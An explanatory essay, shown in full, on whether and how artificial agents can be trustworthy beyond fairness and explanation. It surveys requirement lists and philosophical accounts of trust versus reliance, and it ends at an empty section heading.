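# What makes an artificial agent trustworthy, and how this differs from fairness and explanation

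## The question and the terms it needs

Trustworthiness is the property that makes a person, an institution or a machine deserve trust. Philosophers have long studied it in people. More recently, governments, companies and computer scientists have applied the word to artificial intelligence, mostly in the phrase "trustworthy AI", and they have a practical reason. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, note that if physicians and patients don't trust an AI system's diagnoses, they are unlikely to follow its recommendations, even when doing so would help the patient. A doctor who trusts a system that does not deserve it may also harm patients, for example by sending home a patient who needs treatment.

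Suppose a hospital uses an AI system that reads scans as they arrive, ranks patients by urgency and books further tests for those near the top. The hospital has compared the system's miss rate (the share of serious cases it overlooks) between men and women and between age groups, and found no worrying gap. The system also prints a reason for each patient's rank, such as a shadow on the left lung that has grown since the spring. A doctor using the ranking could still reasonably ask whether to trust it. The miss rates could be equal but high, and the printed reason could sound right without having played any part in producing the ranking. The system might also handle ordinary days well but make a bad decision the first time two urgent patients need the same scanner.

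So the hospital has checked for fairness and supplied explanations, and the doctor's question is still open.

### The terms

The system in the example is an artificial agent, meaning an AI system that pursues goals by choosing and taking actions with some independence from moment-to-moment human direction. It counts as an agent because it books scanner time and calls a patient in before anybody has looked at the scan. A program that only showed a probability beside each scan would not count, because it would leave every action to the doctor. Official definitions are usually wider. The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an "AI system" as any engineered or machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives, with varying levels of autonomy.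 Artificial agents are at the more autonomous end of that range.

Trust is a three-part relation in which A (the trustor) trusts B (the trustee) to do X (the task). The doctor may trust the agent to spot a collapsed lung but not to decide who gets the last scanner slot of the day, so we can't say whether she trusts it without naming the task. Simion and Kelp likewise treat trustworthiness as relative to a particular task, and they add that the relevant tasks depend on who is asking. When people call a physician trustworthy, her patients may have different actions in mind than people with a stake in the hospital do. The same presumably applies to the agent, since a radiologist, a patient and a finance director would each want to trust it to do something different.

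To rely on someone or something is to act on the assumption that they will behave in a certain way. People rely on the weather not to turn twenty degrees colder without warning, and on the corner shop to be there tomorrow. Trust is reliance plus a further element. Philosophers disagree about what that element is, but it is the reason a trustee can let the trustor down and not merely disappoint them.

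Trustworthiness is the quality in a trustee that makes it deserve trust, whether or not anyone recognises that quality. Perceived trustworthiness is people's judgement of whether a trustee deserves trust, and it can change when trustworthiness does not. For example, if the vendor redesigns the screen, the doctors may rate the agent more highly even though it reads scans no better than before.

Fairness means treating the people a decision affects without unjustified differences. Researchers often measure it by comparing groups, as the hospital did with its miss rates. An explanation is an account, addressed to a person, of why a system produced an output or took an action. In the hospital, fairness concerns how the rankings affect patients relative to one another, while explanation concerns what the doctor gets to know. Neither is obviously the same as whether the agent deserves the doctor's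 trust with a given task.

### Malle's talk of 2022

Bertram Malle of Brown University raised this question in an invited talk, "Beyond Fairness and Explanation: Foundations of Trustworthiness of Artificial Agents", at the fifth AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) at Keble College, Oxford, on 2 August 2022 (AIES programme guide, 2022). There is little written record of the talk. Its entry in the proceedings is one page long, according to the computer science bibliography dblp (*AIES 2022*, 2022). Michael Paulus, a university librarian who attended, wrote two sentences about it in AI and Faith's *Conference Report from AI, Ethics and Society*. Paulus reports that Malle saw a need to translate values such as fairness into concrete norms specific to a community, and held that such norms can provide justifiable explanations on which to build trust in artificial agents. *Understanding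 AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also credits Malle with five elements of trustworthiness: competence, reliability, transparency, benevolence and ethical integrity.

On this evidence, "beyond" means "in addition to". Paulus's summary includes both fairness and explanation, and Malle seems to have added a layer underneath them, the norms of a particular community. The talk did not settle the matter for Malle. The abstract of a later talk, in Origen Workshop's *Talk title and abstract now posted*, lists three questions, the first of which is whether it even makes sense to treat large language models as agents that "have trustworthiness".

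### The requirement lists

People usually encounter the phrase "trustworthy AI" in a requirement list, an official or industry list of features that such AI should have. Two lists are especially influential. *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in 2019 by a High-Level Expert Group that the European Commission set up, has seven requirements. NIST's framework, released on 26 January 2023, names seven characteristics. The two lists roughly correspond.

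| EU expert group | NIST |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | (no counterpart) |
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful biases managed |
| Societal and environmental well-being | (no counterpart) |
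| Accountability | Accountable and transparent |

*Keep Trusting*, a paper on whether the concept of trust fits artificial systems, notes that the guidelines containing the European list inspired the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Artificial Intelligence Act. The EU has since passed the Act.

The American list is voluntary and may change. NIST is revising version 1.0 of its *AI Risk Management Framework*, according to a notice on the framework's main page. Part of the revision follows an instruction from the White House, which told NIST in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 to eliminate references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The instruction does not mention the fairness characteristic, which NIST may well keep. NIST is also extending the framework to critical infrastructure. On 7 April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy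 AI in that area, meant to guide operators towards particular risk management practices.

### Two objections to lists

If NIST did drop or add an item, nobody could tell whether the list had become a better description of trustworthy AI just by comparing the two versions. Simion and Kelp think every list of this kind has this fault. They argue that even if a list perfectly separated trustworthy systems from untrustworthy ones, we would not know why it worked, or why explainability belonged on it and transparency did not. If both belonged, we would not know what they had in common that put them there. Purves, Sturm and Madock make the same point in a 2024 conference abstract, *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*. They accept that fairness, accountability and transparency are valuable objectives, but complain that the people who propose them as criteria have not explained why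 meeting them makes a system worthy of trust.

NIST offers something like a rationale in the overview of its *AI Risk Management Framework*, where it writes that trustworthy systems often need to respond to many criteria "that are of value to interested parties". This is too broad. The hospital values a low price and everyone in it values a quick answer, but neither has much to do with whether a system deserves trust.

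The gap matters most for systems that the list's writers did not have in mind. Simion and Kelp warn that a list without a rationale may cover only the standard cases of trustworthy AI, so people who go by it risk relying on an unusual system that is untrustworthy or refusing to trust one that is trustworthy. The hospital agent could easily be such a case, since criteria written with scan-classifying programs in mind might well not cover when a program should book a test and when it should stop and ask.

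Their other objection is that lists fail to separate trustworthiness from reliability. If trust is more than reliance, a trustworthy system must be more than reliable, and it is not clear that the listed features provide what else is needed. A good thermostat keeps the room at the temperature on the dial, does no harm, treats everyone in the room alike, and comes with a manual that explains how it works. It would meet quite a few of the criteria in the table, but few people would say it deserves their trust in the way a good nurse does.

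Singh and Singh reach a similar conclusion in *Wasabi* with a different argument. They start from a well-known model in which trust rests on the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity, and they argue that fairness, explainability and accountability cover these three inadequately. A system could therefore have all the listed properties and still fall short of trustworthiness. Adding the missing properties to the list might meet this objection, but Simion and Kelp's objections would apply to the longer list too.

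People who write lists can fairly reply that a checklist helps organisations manage risk without any theory behind it, as a pilot's does. Mehrotra and colleagues partly agree, observing that compliance requirements are often what gets responsible-AI work started and funded in companies. They also warn of "ethics washing", in which an organisation meets the procedural requirements without fixing the underlying problem. The reply seems right except when two items on the list conflict. If the hospital has to choose between a more accurate agent and a more explainable one, the list can't help it decide, because the hospital would need to know what each item was for.

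### How researchers use the word

Mehrotra and colleagues checked whether researchers, unlike officials, had settled the meaning of trustworthiness. They searched two conferences, AIES and FAccT (the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency), for papers from 2018 to 2025 that contain the word "trustworthiness". AIES 2025 was left out because its proceedings were not yet published. After removing six extended abstracts, they had 235 papers to screen. They then excluded surveys, literature reviews and papers that discussed the need for trustworthiness without defining, measuring or modelling it. A paper with another main subject could stay in if it explained how its findings related to trustworthiness. The screening left 43 papers, fewer than one in five.

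Those 43 papers do not share a concept of trustworthiness. The reviewers sorted the definitions into seven themes, including transparency, audits and benchmarks, the human-like impression a system makes, ethical considerations such as fairness, and technical robustness. They describe the result as contested. The sharpest conflict they find is between researchers who think trustworthiness depends on people being able to see how a system works and researchers who think it depends on demonstrated reliability, however opaque the system is. If the doctor's agent has an excellent record but nobody can see how it works, the first group would tell her to hold back and the second would tell her to go ahead.

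Transparency came up in 21 of the 43 papers, accountability and explainability in 12 each, and safety and reliability in only three each. These counts may not represent the wider field, because a conference with fairness, accountability and transparency in its name will attract papers about them. The reviewers suggest repeating the exercise at the large technical conferences. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022), which looked at publications on trustworthy AI more generally, still found similar inconsistency. It reports that papers differ over who does the trusting, in what, on what basis, with what objective and why, and that they explain little about trust itself.

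The finding about measurement is more troubling because it does not depend on which topics a conference attracts. Mehrotra and colleagues report that researchers conflate measuring trust, which is a state of the trustor's mind, with measuring trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. Some studies used questionnaires or counted how often people accepted the system's answer, while others used technical scores such as precision. The reviewers found the relation between the two kinds of measure "theoretically underdeveloped". If the hospital's doctors rate the agent six out of seven for trustworthiness, the hospital learns what they think of the agent. How much the rating reveals about the agent itself depends on how good the doctors are at judging agents, which the questionnaire does not test.

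In 34 of the 43 papers, the reviewers found no explicit verification or validation, meaning no attempt to confirm with objective evidence, or under real conditions of use, that the system had the qualities in question. Of the nine papers that did make some attempt, five used surveys, which again measure people's perceptions. Better instruments would help, but probably not enough. As the reviewers say, there is no ground truth about what level of trustworthiness a given performance or explainability score represents, and it is hard to see how there could be one while people disagree about what the scores are supposed to measure.

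### Five demands on an account

The objections to lists and the state of the research suggest that a foundational account of trustworthiness should enable someone who holds it to do the following.

1. Say what trustworthiness is, in terms general enough to decide cases that nobody had in mind beforehand.
2. Explain why any item on a requirement list matters, where it does matter. This includes explaining why an item might count for a great deal in one setting and for little in another.
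3. Apply the notion to artificial agents without assuming that they have a human mind. An account on which the agent must first feel goodwill towards the doctor would end the inquiry before anyone had looked at the agent.
4. Keep trustworthiness distinct from mere reliability, so that the thermostat does not qualify simply by working.
5. Tell a trustor what evidence to look for. The doctor cannot inspect trustworthiness directly, and Mehrotra and colleagues doubt that companies with a product to sell will volunteer signs that it deserves only modest trust.

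Meeting either the third or the fourth demand alone is fairly easy, but meeting both is hard. Purves and colleagues call this a core challenge for any account of trustworthy AI. They see a dilemma in the existing accounts. Either only full agents can be trustworthy, which makes talk of trustworthy AI nonsense, or trustworthiness is just reliability. Donati (2025) looks for the same middle ground, arguing against both those who dismiss trust in autonomous agents as misplaced and those who apply the framework of "genuine" trust to it.

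Simion and Kelp mention one philosopher, Ryan, who holds that no account of trust in the proper sense applies to AI, and that people should speak only of relying on it. If Ryan is right, there is no middle ground to find, and the five demands cannot all be met. The doctor should then ask how reliable the agent is, and reserve the question of trust for the people who built it and the hospital that runs it.

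## How trust differs from reliance

Ryan's claim that people can rely on AI but never trust it depends on what trust adds to reliance. Philosophers have mostly studied that question in people, so suppose a nurse does the hospital agent's job. He ranks the patients by urgency and books their tests, and the doctor plans her day around his list. She relies on him, but it is less clear what else has to be true before she trusts him.

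### Being let down

Reliance does not require certainty. Under the philosopher Richard Holton's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a person who relies on something happening only has to plan as if it will. The doctor may have doubts about the nurse and still rely on him, because she has no time to read all the scans herself.

Reliance can continue after trust has gone. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the source of most of the modern debate, gives the example of a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned some of the food. Customers with nowhere else to go still rely on the shop, but with suspicion. For Baier, the difference is that people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day,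 but he would not have let them down. Similarly, if an alarm clock fails to ring, its owner may miss a train and be furious, but the clock has not let the owner down the way a friend who had promised to call would have.

Philosophers since Baier have tended to focus on betrayal and overlook her phrase "let down". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that this was a mistake. A climber who drops a partner's rope, or an author who misses an agreed deadline, has let someone down without betraying them. If the author finishes the paper but sends it to a rival journal, the editor may well feel betrayed, because their arrangement called for some loyalty. Counting cases where someone is only let down makes Baier's test easier to apply to ordinary situations. If the nurse forgets to book a scan, calling it betrayal would be melodramatic, but the doctor can reasonably expect an apology.

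### Good bets and shared interests

The simplest accounts of trust add almost nothing to reliance. Karen Jones calls them "risk-assessment views", and Diego Gambetta's is a standard example. On these views, trusting someone means judging that the risk of relying on them is low enough. *Demoralising Trust* compares this to a gamble, in which people weigh what they stand to gain against the chance that the other person will not act as expected. A trustworthy person is then anyone willing to do what others rely on them to do, for whatever reason. The view works best where people know each other's records and little else. For example, an agency doctor working a single shift at the hospital can find out how accurate the nurse's lists have been, but will probably never learn what the nurse is like as a person.

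By this definition, the owner of a good alarm clock trusts it, because the clock is a good bet. A defender of the definition could accept this and say that feeling let down is something extra that people attach to some bets and not to others. That reply is harder to make about Baier's shop. Suppose the shop hires security guards who frighten off would-be poisoners. The food may be as safe as ever, and the customers may know it, but they have still stopped trusting their neighbours, and the level of risk can't explain that loss.

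Russell Hardin argues that trustworthy people do what they are trusted to do because they want to keep up their relationship with the trustor, which leads them to "encapsulate" the trustor's interests in their own. A garage that wants its customers back next year has this sort of reason to fix their brakes properly. The account suits the many dealings in which people can predict little about one another except what is in their self-interest.

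The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employer who treats the women who work for him reasonably well, but only because he wants to keep them around so that he can daydream about having sex with them. He looks after enough of their interests to make sure that the relationship lasts. The women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his reason.

Hardin's defenders might answer that the employer ignores the women's interest in not being objectified, and so fails Hardin's own standard. But since the women don't know about the daydreams, he loses nothing by ignoring that interest, and a wish to keep the relationship going gives him no reason to respect it. It would be fairer to Hardin to ask what the women trust the employer to do. He may well be trustworthy about paying them on time, but he is not trustworthy about regarding them as colleagues, and self-interest does not seem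 able to explain why.

### Goodwill

Baier thought that people who trust someone rely on that person's goodwill. A customer may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits to keep poisoners out, and may also trust the shopkeeper to want his customers unharmed. Baier first defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". The word "accepted" misled some readers, and Baier explained in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997) that trust need not start with a voluntary act and that the trustor need not have imagined a betrayal. The employer is no problem for this account, because he does not treat the women well out of goodwill towards them.

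Baier soon added that to trust is to let someone take care of something one values, with some discretion over how to do it. The trustee therefore needs to understand the limits of the task as well as have goodwill. A babysitter who starts painting the nursery purple because she thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if she meant well.

Critics have questioned whether trust requires goodwill. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, cites Onora O'Neill's observation that patients may trust a doctor simply for being professional. Kindness can even make someone less trustworthy. *Demoralising Trust* takes from Carolyn McLeod the example of a doctor who is reluctant to tell patients how ill they are, for fear of distressing them. In her early work, Jones stretched "goodwill" to cover conscientiousness and similar qualities, but she later worried that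 this made the word "a meaningless catchall" for any positive motive, and she gave up the theory. McLeod instead argues that trustors expect moral integrity. They expect the trustee to do what the trustee thinks is right, and to agree with them closely enough about what that is.

Goodwill also seems not to be sufficient for trust. Holton pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on a victim's goodwill to get her money but does not trust her. Unwelcome trust raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a colleague assumes that the nurse will always cover her weekend shifts. He minds her counting on him, though not her thinking him kind. If trusting him only meant being optimistic about his goodwill, he would have nothing to object to.

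Jones's early theory had an answer to the second of these cases. She said that trustors also expect the trustee to be "favorably moved by the thought" that someone is counting on them, and the nurse can resent that expectation. But the trickster has the same expectation. When he tells his victim that he has lost his wallet and has nobody else to turn to, he hopes that his dependence on her will move her. Zac Cogley's amendment handles the trickster better, because it holds that trustors believe the trustee owes them goodwill, which no trickster believes about a victim.

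### What entitles a trustor to expect something

Cogley used the word "owes" to draw on a distinction between predicting that someone will do something and holding that they ought to do it. Margaret Urban Walker calls the second a normative expectation and thinks it separates trust from reliance. Motives then matter much less, and Walker allows that a trustworthy person may act from pride in the job or fear of a penalty.

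Holton's own account of trust was close to this. He said that when people trust, they take a "participant stance" towards the trustee, treating them as a person responsible for their actions, and are ready to feel betrayed. Katherine Hawley objected that people also take this stance in many situations that don't involve trust. A man might come to rely on his partner to make dinner every night, and regard her as a responsible person, although she has never wanted dinner to be a matter of trust. If she doesn't cook one evening, he isn't entitled to feel betrayed. An account of this kind therefore has to say when a trustor is entitled to expect something of a trustee.

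In her later work, Jones bases the expectation on the trustor's reliance itself. A trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on them as a reason to do what that person is counting on them to do. They can act from various motives, such as love or duty, but not from indifference or ill will, because an indifferent or hostile person would be unlikely to see the reason. This fits O'Neill's doctor, who may feel nothing in particular for a patient and still find the patient's dependence a compelling reason to take care. If the trustor must also think that the trustee ought to respond to the reliance, the account can exclude the trickster, who only predicts that his victim will.

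The account has difficulty explaining trust in people who don't know they are trusted. Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit, who hold a version of it, say that the trustor has to make the reliance clear to the trustee, but Baier thought that people often trust others without the others noticing. A patient may trust a laboratory technician whom she will never meet. Perhaps it is enough that the technician knows patients in general depend on the results, but that is a weaker condition than McGeer and Pettit's. The account also has difficulty with unwelcome trust. If reliance always gives the other person a reason, other things being equal, the man who counts on his dinner gives his partner a reason to cook it merely by doing so. Jones's defenders can say that the reason is slight and easily outweighed, but Hawley's view that there is no such reason seems closer to the truth.

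For Hawley, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes her example of a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch to work and lets her eat the leftovers. She relies on the food without trusting the colleague to bring it. If they start planning their lunches together, the colleague takes on something like a commitment, so she could fairly expect an apology if the colleague left her without lunch.

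Hawley also wanted to explain distrust, which she defined as believing that someone has a commitment and not relying on them to meet it. Her definition has an advantage over goodwill accounts, since people distrust the careless as well as the malicious. It also explains why not relying on someone is often no insult. In the examples on a University of St Andrews page about her work, nobody distrusts a table because it can't tell the time, or their friends because they don't supply champagne five days a week.

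On Hawley's account, commitments can be implicit, trivial, unwelcome or simply part of a role, and the trustee need not act because of them. Someone who behaves in accordance with a commitment is trustworthy in that respect "regardless of motive". The employer with the daydreams therefore counts as trustworthy if he does what he has committed himself to do. Hawley would presumably accept this and say that the employer's fault is something other than untrustworthiness. Readers who doubt this may prefer the account in *Demoralising Trust*, on which the trustor expects a commitment to move the trustee to act. That commitment could be to a person, a value or a project, and need not be moral.

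Andrew Kirton offers a counterexample. After a navy ship sank, an enlisted man in the water trusted the rescuers to ignore their commitment to save officers first, because the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. The rescuers saved the officers first, and he nearly drowned. He felt betrayed, although they had kept their commitment. One could answer that the rescuers also had an unspoken commitment to help whoever was in most danger. That may be right, but if we can find a commitment whenever somebody feels betrayed, "commitment" becomes a catchall like "goodwill". Jason D'Cruz raises a problem for the definition of distrust. A financier bets that borrowers will default. He believes they have a commitment to repay and doesn't rely on them to do it, but it seems wrong to say that he distrusts them.

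Philip Nickel's account requires the trustor to believe more. The trustor must believe that the trustee has a moral obligation to do what they are trusted to do, and that this obligation will motivate them. The nurse fits this account well because he knows that patients could die if he is careless. The account directly explains why a trustor may blame a trustee who fails, and it excludes the trickster, whose victim has no obligation to hand over her savings. Thieves who trust one another look like a counterexample. Nickel answers that thieves can hold each other to obligations, and feel betrayed when someone breaks them, without thinking that the obligations have moral grounds.

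*Demoralising Trust* raises a different objection, based on close relationships. People who love each other often trust each other to do more than morality demands, and a relationship can fail with nobody at fault. The disappointment may hurt as much as betrayal. If that is still a failure of trust, then people can trust someone to do something without thinking that person is obliged to do it.

### Trust as not asking

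Nguyen starts from a loss of trust that none of these accounts describes well. After another driver swerved across a country road and hit his car head-on, he no longer trusted other drivers, in the sense that he could no longer drive without wondering about them. Yet his estimate of the average driver's goodwill and responsiveness had not changed, and he relied on other drivers as much as before.

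Nguyen concludes that one form of trust is an unquestioning attitude. To trust someone or something to do a thing is to be disposed to accept straight away that it will and to deflect questions about whether it will. He compares this to making a resolution, which is useful because it stops people from reopening a decision every time they waver. Nobody has the time or attention to re-examine everything they depend on. The attitude comes in degrees, and breaking it takes stronger evidence than the small doubts that would count if the person were still making up their mind.

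People can have an attitude like this toward things that have no mind. An experienced climber trusts her rope in the sense that she doesn't think about whether it is reliable, and people who have been through an earthquake say that they no longer trust the ground. A sound sleeper who never wonders about the alarm clock trusts it too, so Nguyen disagrees with the other philosophers about this case. He admits that many of them find talk of being "betrayed by the ground" bizarre. He argues that people make the things they trust part of their own functioning, so a failure feels like being let down by their own memory or shaking hands. He doesn't think that people can morally criticise objects such as ropes.

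Some trust comes with a great deal of questioning, which is a problem for Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude. A beginner on a climbing wall may keep telling herself to trust the rope, and Holton built his account around the "trust fall", in which people decide to drop backwards into the arms of others. Nguyen replies that these people are still learning to trust. That seems right about the beginner, but it is less convincing about a patient who thinks hard about the risks of an operation, chooses a surgeon, and lies awake the night before. Nguyen can accept that she trusts her surgeon, because he presents the unquestioning attitude as only one form of trust. His account is also much more informative about the trustor's state of mind than about what would make a trustee deserve trust, since the only requirement it places on a rope is that it hold.

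### Lending the car

Parents sometimes lend a teenage son the car even though they believe he may well misuse it, because they hope that being trusted will eventually make him more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. It is a problem for any account, including Nickel's, on which trusting someone means believing that they will do what they are trusted to do. Baier's definition has trouble if the parents expect him to be careless and indifferent, and Nguyen's clearly does not fit parents who spend the evening worrying about what he is doing with the car. Treating trust as risk assessment works better than one might expect, because a large enough benefit, such as a more responsible son, can justify taking a poor risk.

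Jones's later account can explain why the parents' plan might work. If a person's reliance gives others a reason to act, handing over the keys gives the teenager a new reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Paul Faulkner's similar argument that acts of trust can create trusting relationships as well as sustain them. Neither argument settles whether the parents trust their son now, when they doubt that he will see the reason.

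Some philosophers set such cases aside as exceptions. Others, such as Karen Frost-Arnold, deny that trust requires belief. On this view, the parents can accept that the car will come back safely, meaning that they use it as a premise in planning tomorrow's school run, without believing it. Hawley can say something similar if reliance is only planning on a supposition, as in Holton's account. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* separates trusting behaviour from an attitude of trust. Soldiers who come out with their hands up are trusting the enemy not to shoot, even if they are fairly sure that the enemy will. The parents likewise act trustingly but have an attitude of distrust. This last answer seems the best, because it lets us say both that the parents trusted him with the car and that they didn't trust him.

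### Does monitoring displace trust?

If the doctor opened every scan herself before acting on the nurse's list, it would be odd to say that she trusted the list. Cases like this have persuaded many philosophers that monitoring displaces trust. One reason is Baier's point that trusting someone involves giving them discretion. Even a child sent to post a letter has some, since the postbox may be sealed, and the parent trusts him to bring the letter home rather than leave it on the ledge. A parent who walked behind him and corrected each step would take away that discretion.

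Another reason is that trust involves accepting some risk, and monitoring is a way to avoid that risk. According to the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America's *The Moral Weight of Trust*, Baier argued in 1992 that only those with limited knowledge and control can trust others, so an all-knowing and all-powerful God could not trust anyone. She also thought that checking could damage trust, which she called "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even if they were healthy beforehand.

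Many checks do no such harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two things a parent might do after lending a teenager the car to get to work. Secretly following him all the way seems incompatible with trusting him, but buying extra insurance does not. The proposed explanation is that following him is meant to make a betrayal less likely, whereas insurance only limits the damage from one. This fits both cases but not every case. Suppose the hospital reviews a sample of the nurse's lists every three months. The review is meant to make mistakes less likely, yet few people would say it shows that the doctor doesn't trust him.

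Nguyen's distinction between questioning a source in general and questioning a particular thing it tells us fits the review better. He imagines a scientist, Esi, who studies how unreliable human memory is and accepts that hers is unreliable too. She still trusts her memory as long as she doesn't question particular memories, such as the time of an appointment. In the same way, the doctor can ask how accurate the nurse's lists are in general and still act on this morning's list without checking it. She stops trusting the lists, in Nguyen's sense, when she can no longer act on a ranking without checking it first.

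Baier's discussion of marriage suggests that watching someone is not the main threat to trust. She describes a husband who has left the care of the children to his wife and begins to suspect that she has other plans for them. He can watch her more closely and still trust her, as long as she has some goodwill and he leaves her some discretion. If he concludes that only fear keeps her to her duties, he no longer trusts her and is relying on his threats. Baier's moral test is that trust is bad to the extent that either party relies on something in the other, such as fear or ignorance, that would weaken if the other knew of this reliance. By this test, a review that the nurse knows about differs from a secret one that depends on his not knowing.

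*Baier's Hume* lists, among the faults Baier found in trust, both constantly testing the trustee and refusing to check anything for fear of giving offence. Monitoring therefore displaces trust when the trustor checks each action before relying on it or leaves the trustee nothing to decide, but not in general.

### Justified and well-grounded trust

A person can have good reasons to trust someone who doesn't deserve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore distinguishes justified trust, which is rational (for example, because it rests on good evidence), from well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone trustworthy. The women in the example had good reason to trust their employer to respect them, so their trust was justified but not well-grounded. If the doctor trusts a new nurse because she likes his voice, and he happens to be excellent, her trust is well-grounded but not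 justified.

Trust can also be based on good evidence and placed in a trustworthy person only by luck. Suppose the hospital mixes up two nurses with the same name, and the doctor trusts one because of the other's glowing references. If both nurses are excellent, she has good evidence and a trustworthy nurse, but the evidence is about someone else. J. Adam Carter's account of trust covers this kind of case. Carter calls trust successful when the trustee does what the trustor entrusted to them, competent when it comes from a reliable ability to trust the right people, and "apt" only when it succeeds because of that ability. Success in this sense depends on what happens on one occasion, so a trustworthy nurse may still miss a case through bad luck, and a careless one may do well that day.

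How much evidence a trustor needs is less clear. Baier asks for good grounds for confidence in the other person's goodwill, "or at least the absence of good grounds" for expecting ill will or indifference. The doctor could meet the weaker standard on a new nurse's first morning, but probably not the stronger one. What counts as evidence also depends on what trust is. A risk assessor would need little more than two years of accurate lists, but the employer had a good record too, and it revealed nothing about his motives. The parents who lend their son the car have little evidence that he will look after it. They may still be acting sensibly, but their justification is the good that trusting him might do.

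### What each account demands of a trustee

Philosophers have not agreed on any of these accounts, and some, including Thomas Simpson, think trust takes several forms and has no single definition. All the accounts require the trustee to be competent at the task, and the table lists what else each requires of the trustee for trust not to be misplaced. Whether a machine could meet any of these requirements is a separate question.

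| Account | Type of demand | What the trustee needs besides competence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (Gambetta) | Regular behaviour | To be likely enough to do the task, for any reason |
| Encapsulated interest (Hardin) | Motive | To want the relationship to continue, and for that reason to take on the trustor's interests |
| Goodwill (Baier, early Jones) | Motive | To wish the trustor well, or at least bear no ill will; for Jones, also to be moved by the trustor's dependence |
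| Responsiveness (later Jones) | Responsiveness | To treat the trustor's reliance as a reason to do the task |
| Commitment (Hawley) | Commitment | To have a commitment to do the task and to act in accordance with it, from any motive |
| Obligation (Nickel) | Motive | To have an obligation to do the task and to act because of it |
| Unquestioning attitude (Nguyen) | Regular behaviour | To go on performing its function |

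## Whether an artificial agent can be trusted, or only the people behind it

Suppose the hospital replaces the nurse with the artificial agent, which ranks patients as accurately as he did and books the same tests. Many philosophers think the doctor can rely on the agent just as she relied on the nurse, but can't trust it, because it is the wrong kind of thing to trust.

1. Trust requires a trustee that has goodwill, commitments or responsibility for what it does.
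2. Artificial agents have none of these.
3. Therefore people can only rely on artificial agents, and cannot trust them.

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* that this is different from saying that AI is untrustworthy. A nurse who forgets to book scans is untrustworthy, and it makes sense to ask whether a particular nurse is trustworthy. If the argument is right, asking the same thing about the agent is what philosophers call a category mistake, like asking what colour the number seven is.

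### Metzinger and Ryan

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the expert group behind the European guidelines, but in a 2019 newspaper article he attacked their guiding idea, trustworthy AI. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, quotes him calling it "conceptual nonsense" because "only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)". Metzinger also called it a marketing story that industry had invented, which is a separate complaint, since a phrase can be good for marketing and still make sense. His practical worry was that robust AI would make an unethical company or government more effective at behaving unethically. For example, a very dependable ranking agent would help a hospital's owners keep poor patients waiting if they wanted to.

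*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) develops the argument in more detail by dividing trust into five components. Three of these apply easily to the hospital agent, since the doctor can be confident that it will rank the patients, believe that it is competent to do so, and be vulnerable to its mistakes. Problems arise with the other two, betrayal and motive.

Ryan thinks a machine can't satisfy accounts of trust based on goodwill. Engineers may program motivational states into it, but he argues that nothing it does can matter to it, because it can't feel anything. The agent may put every patient with a collapsed lung at the top of the list without caring about any of them. Accounts based on obligation require a trustee that people can appropriately blame and that can tell when it ought to break a trust. For example, someone who has agreed to keep a friend's secret should call the police if the secret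 is that the friend is holding a kidnapped politician in his basement. Ryan doesn't think an artificial agent can bear that sort of responsibility.

The agent does satisfy accounts on which trust is a rational bet. Ryan replies that these accounts actually describe reliance, and he takes his reason from Onora O'Neill. Competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but they can differ over whether to trust that person. People also make peace treaties with enemies who have broken their trust before. So people can trust someone more or less than that person's record supports. This is a good argument against treating trust as a forecast, but it doesn't show that goodwill or responsibility is what separates trust from reliance, because the unquestioning attitude Nguyen describes can also go beyond the record.

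Baier and Nickel would accept the claim that trust requires goodwill, commitments or responsibility, but Gambetta would not. Zanotti and colleagues think the debate stalls here. Philosophers disagree even about which relationships are cases of trust, so they can't test an account by checking whether it picks out the right ones.

Freiman describes two other versions of the argument, which set different requirements for trust. Joanna Bryson holds that trust exists only between peers, and machines are not our peers. Margit Sutrop holds that trust is a two-way process, in which the trustee expresses competence, goodwill and commitment to the trustor. Both requirements seem too strict. A small child trusts her mother without being her peer, and the patient in the last section trusted a laboratory technician she would never meet. Braun, Bleher and Hummel offer more counterexamples, including guide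 dogs. Guide dogs are also a difficult case for Ryan, who says that a dog that tears up the sofa only disappoints its owner. A blind person crossing a road with a guide dog seems to do more than rely on it.

Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, partly because more general systems were still speculative in 2020. Today's agents carry out many tasks that nobody specifically built them for. This doesn't refute him, because his reasons concern feeling and responsibility, and an agent could take on more tasks without acquiring either. But anyone defending his argument now has to argue that it also applies to these more general systems, which he set aside.

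### Choosing a concept of trust

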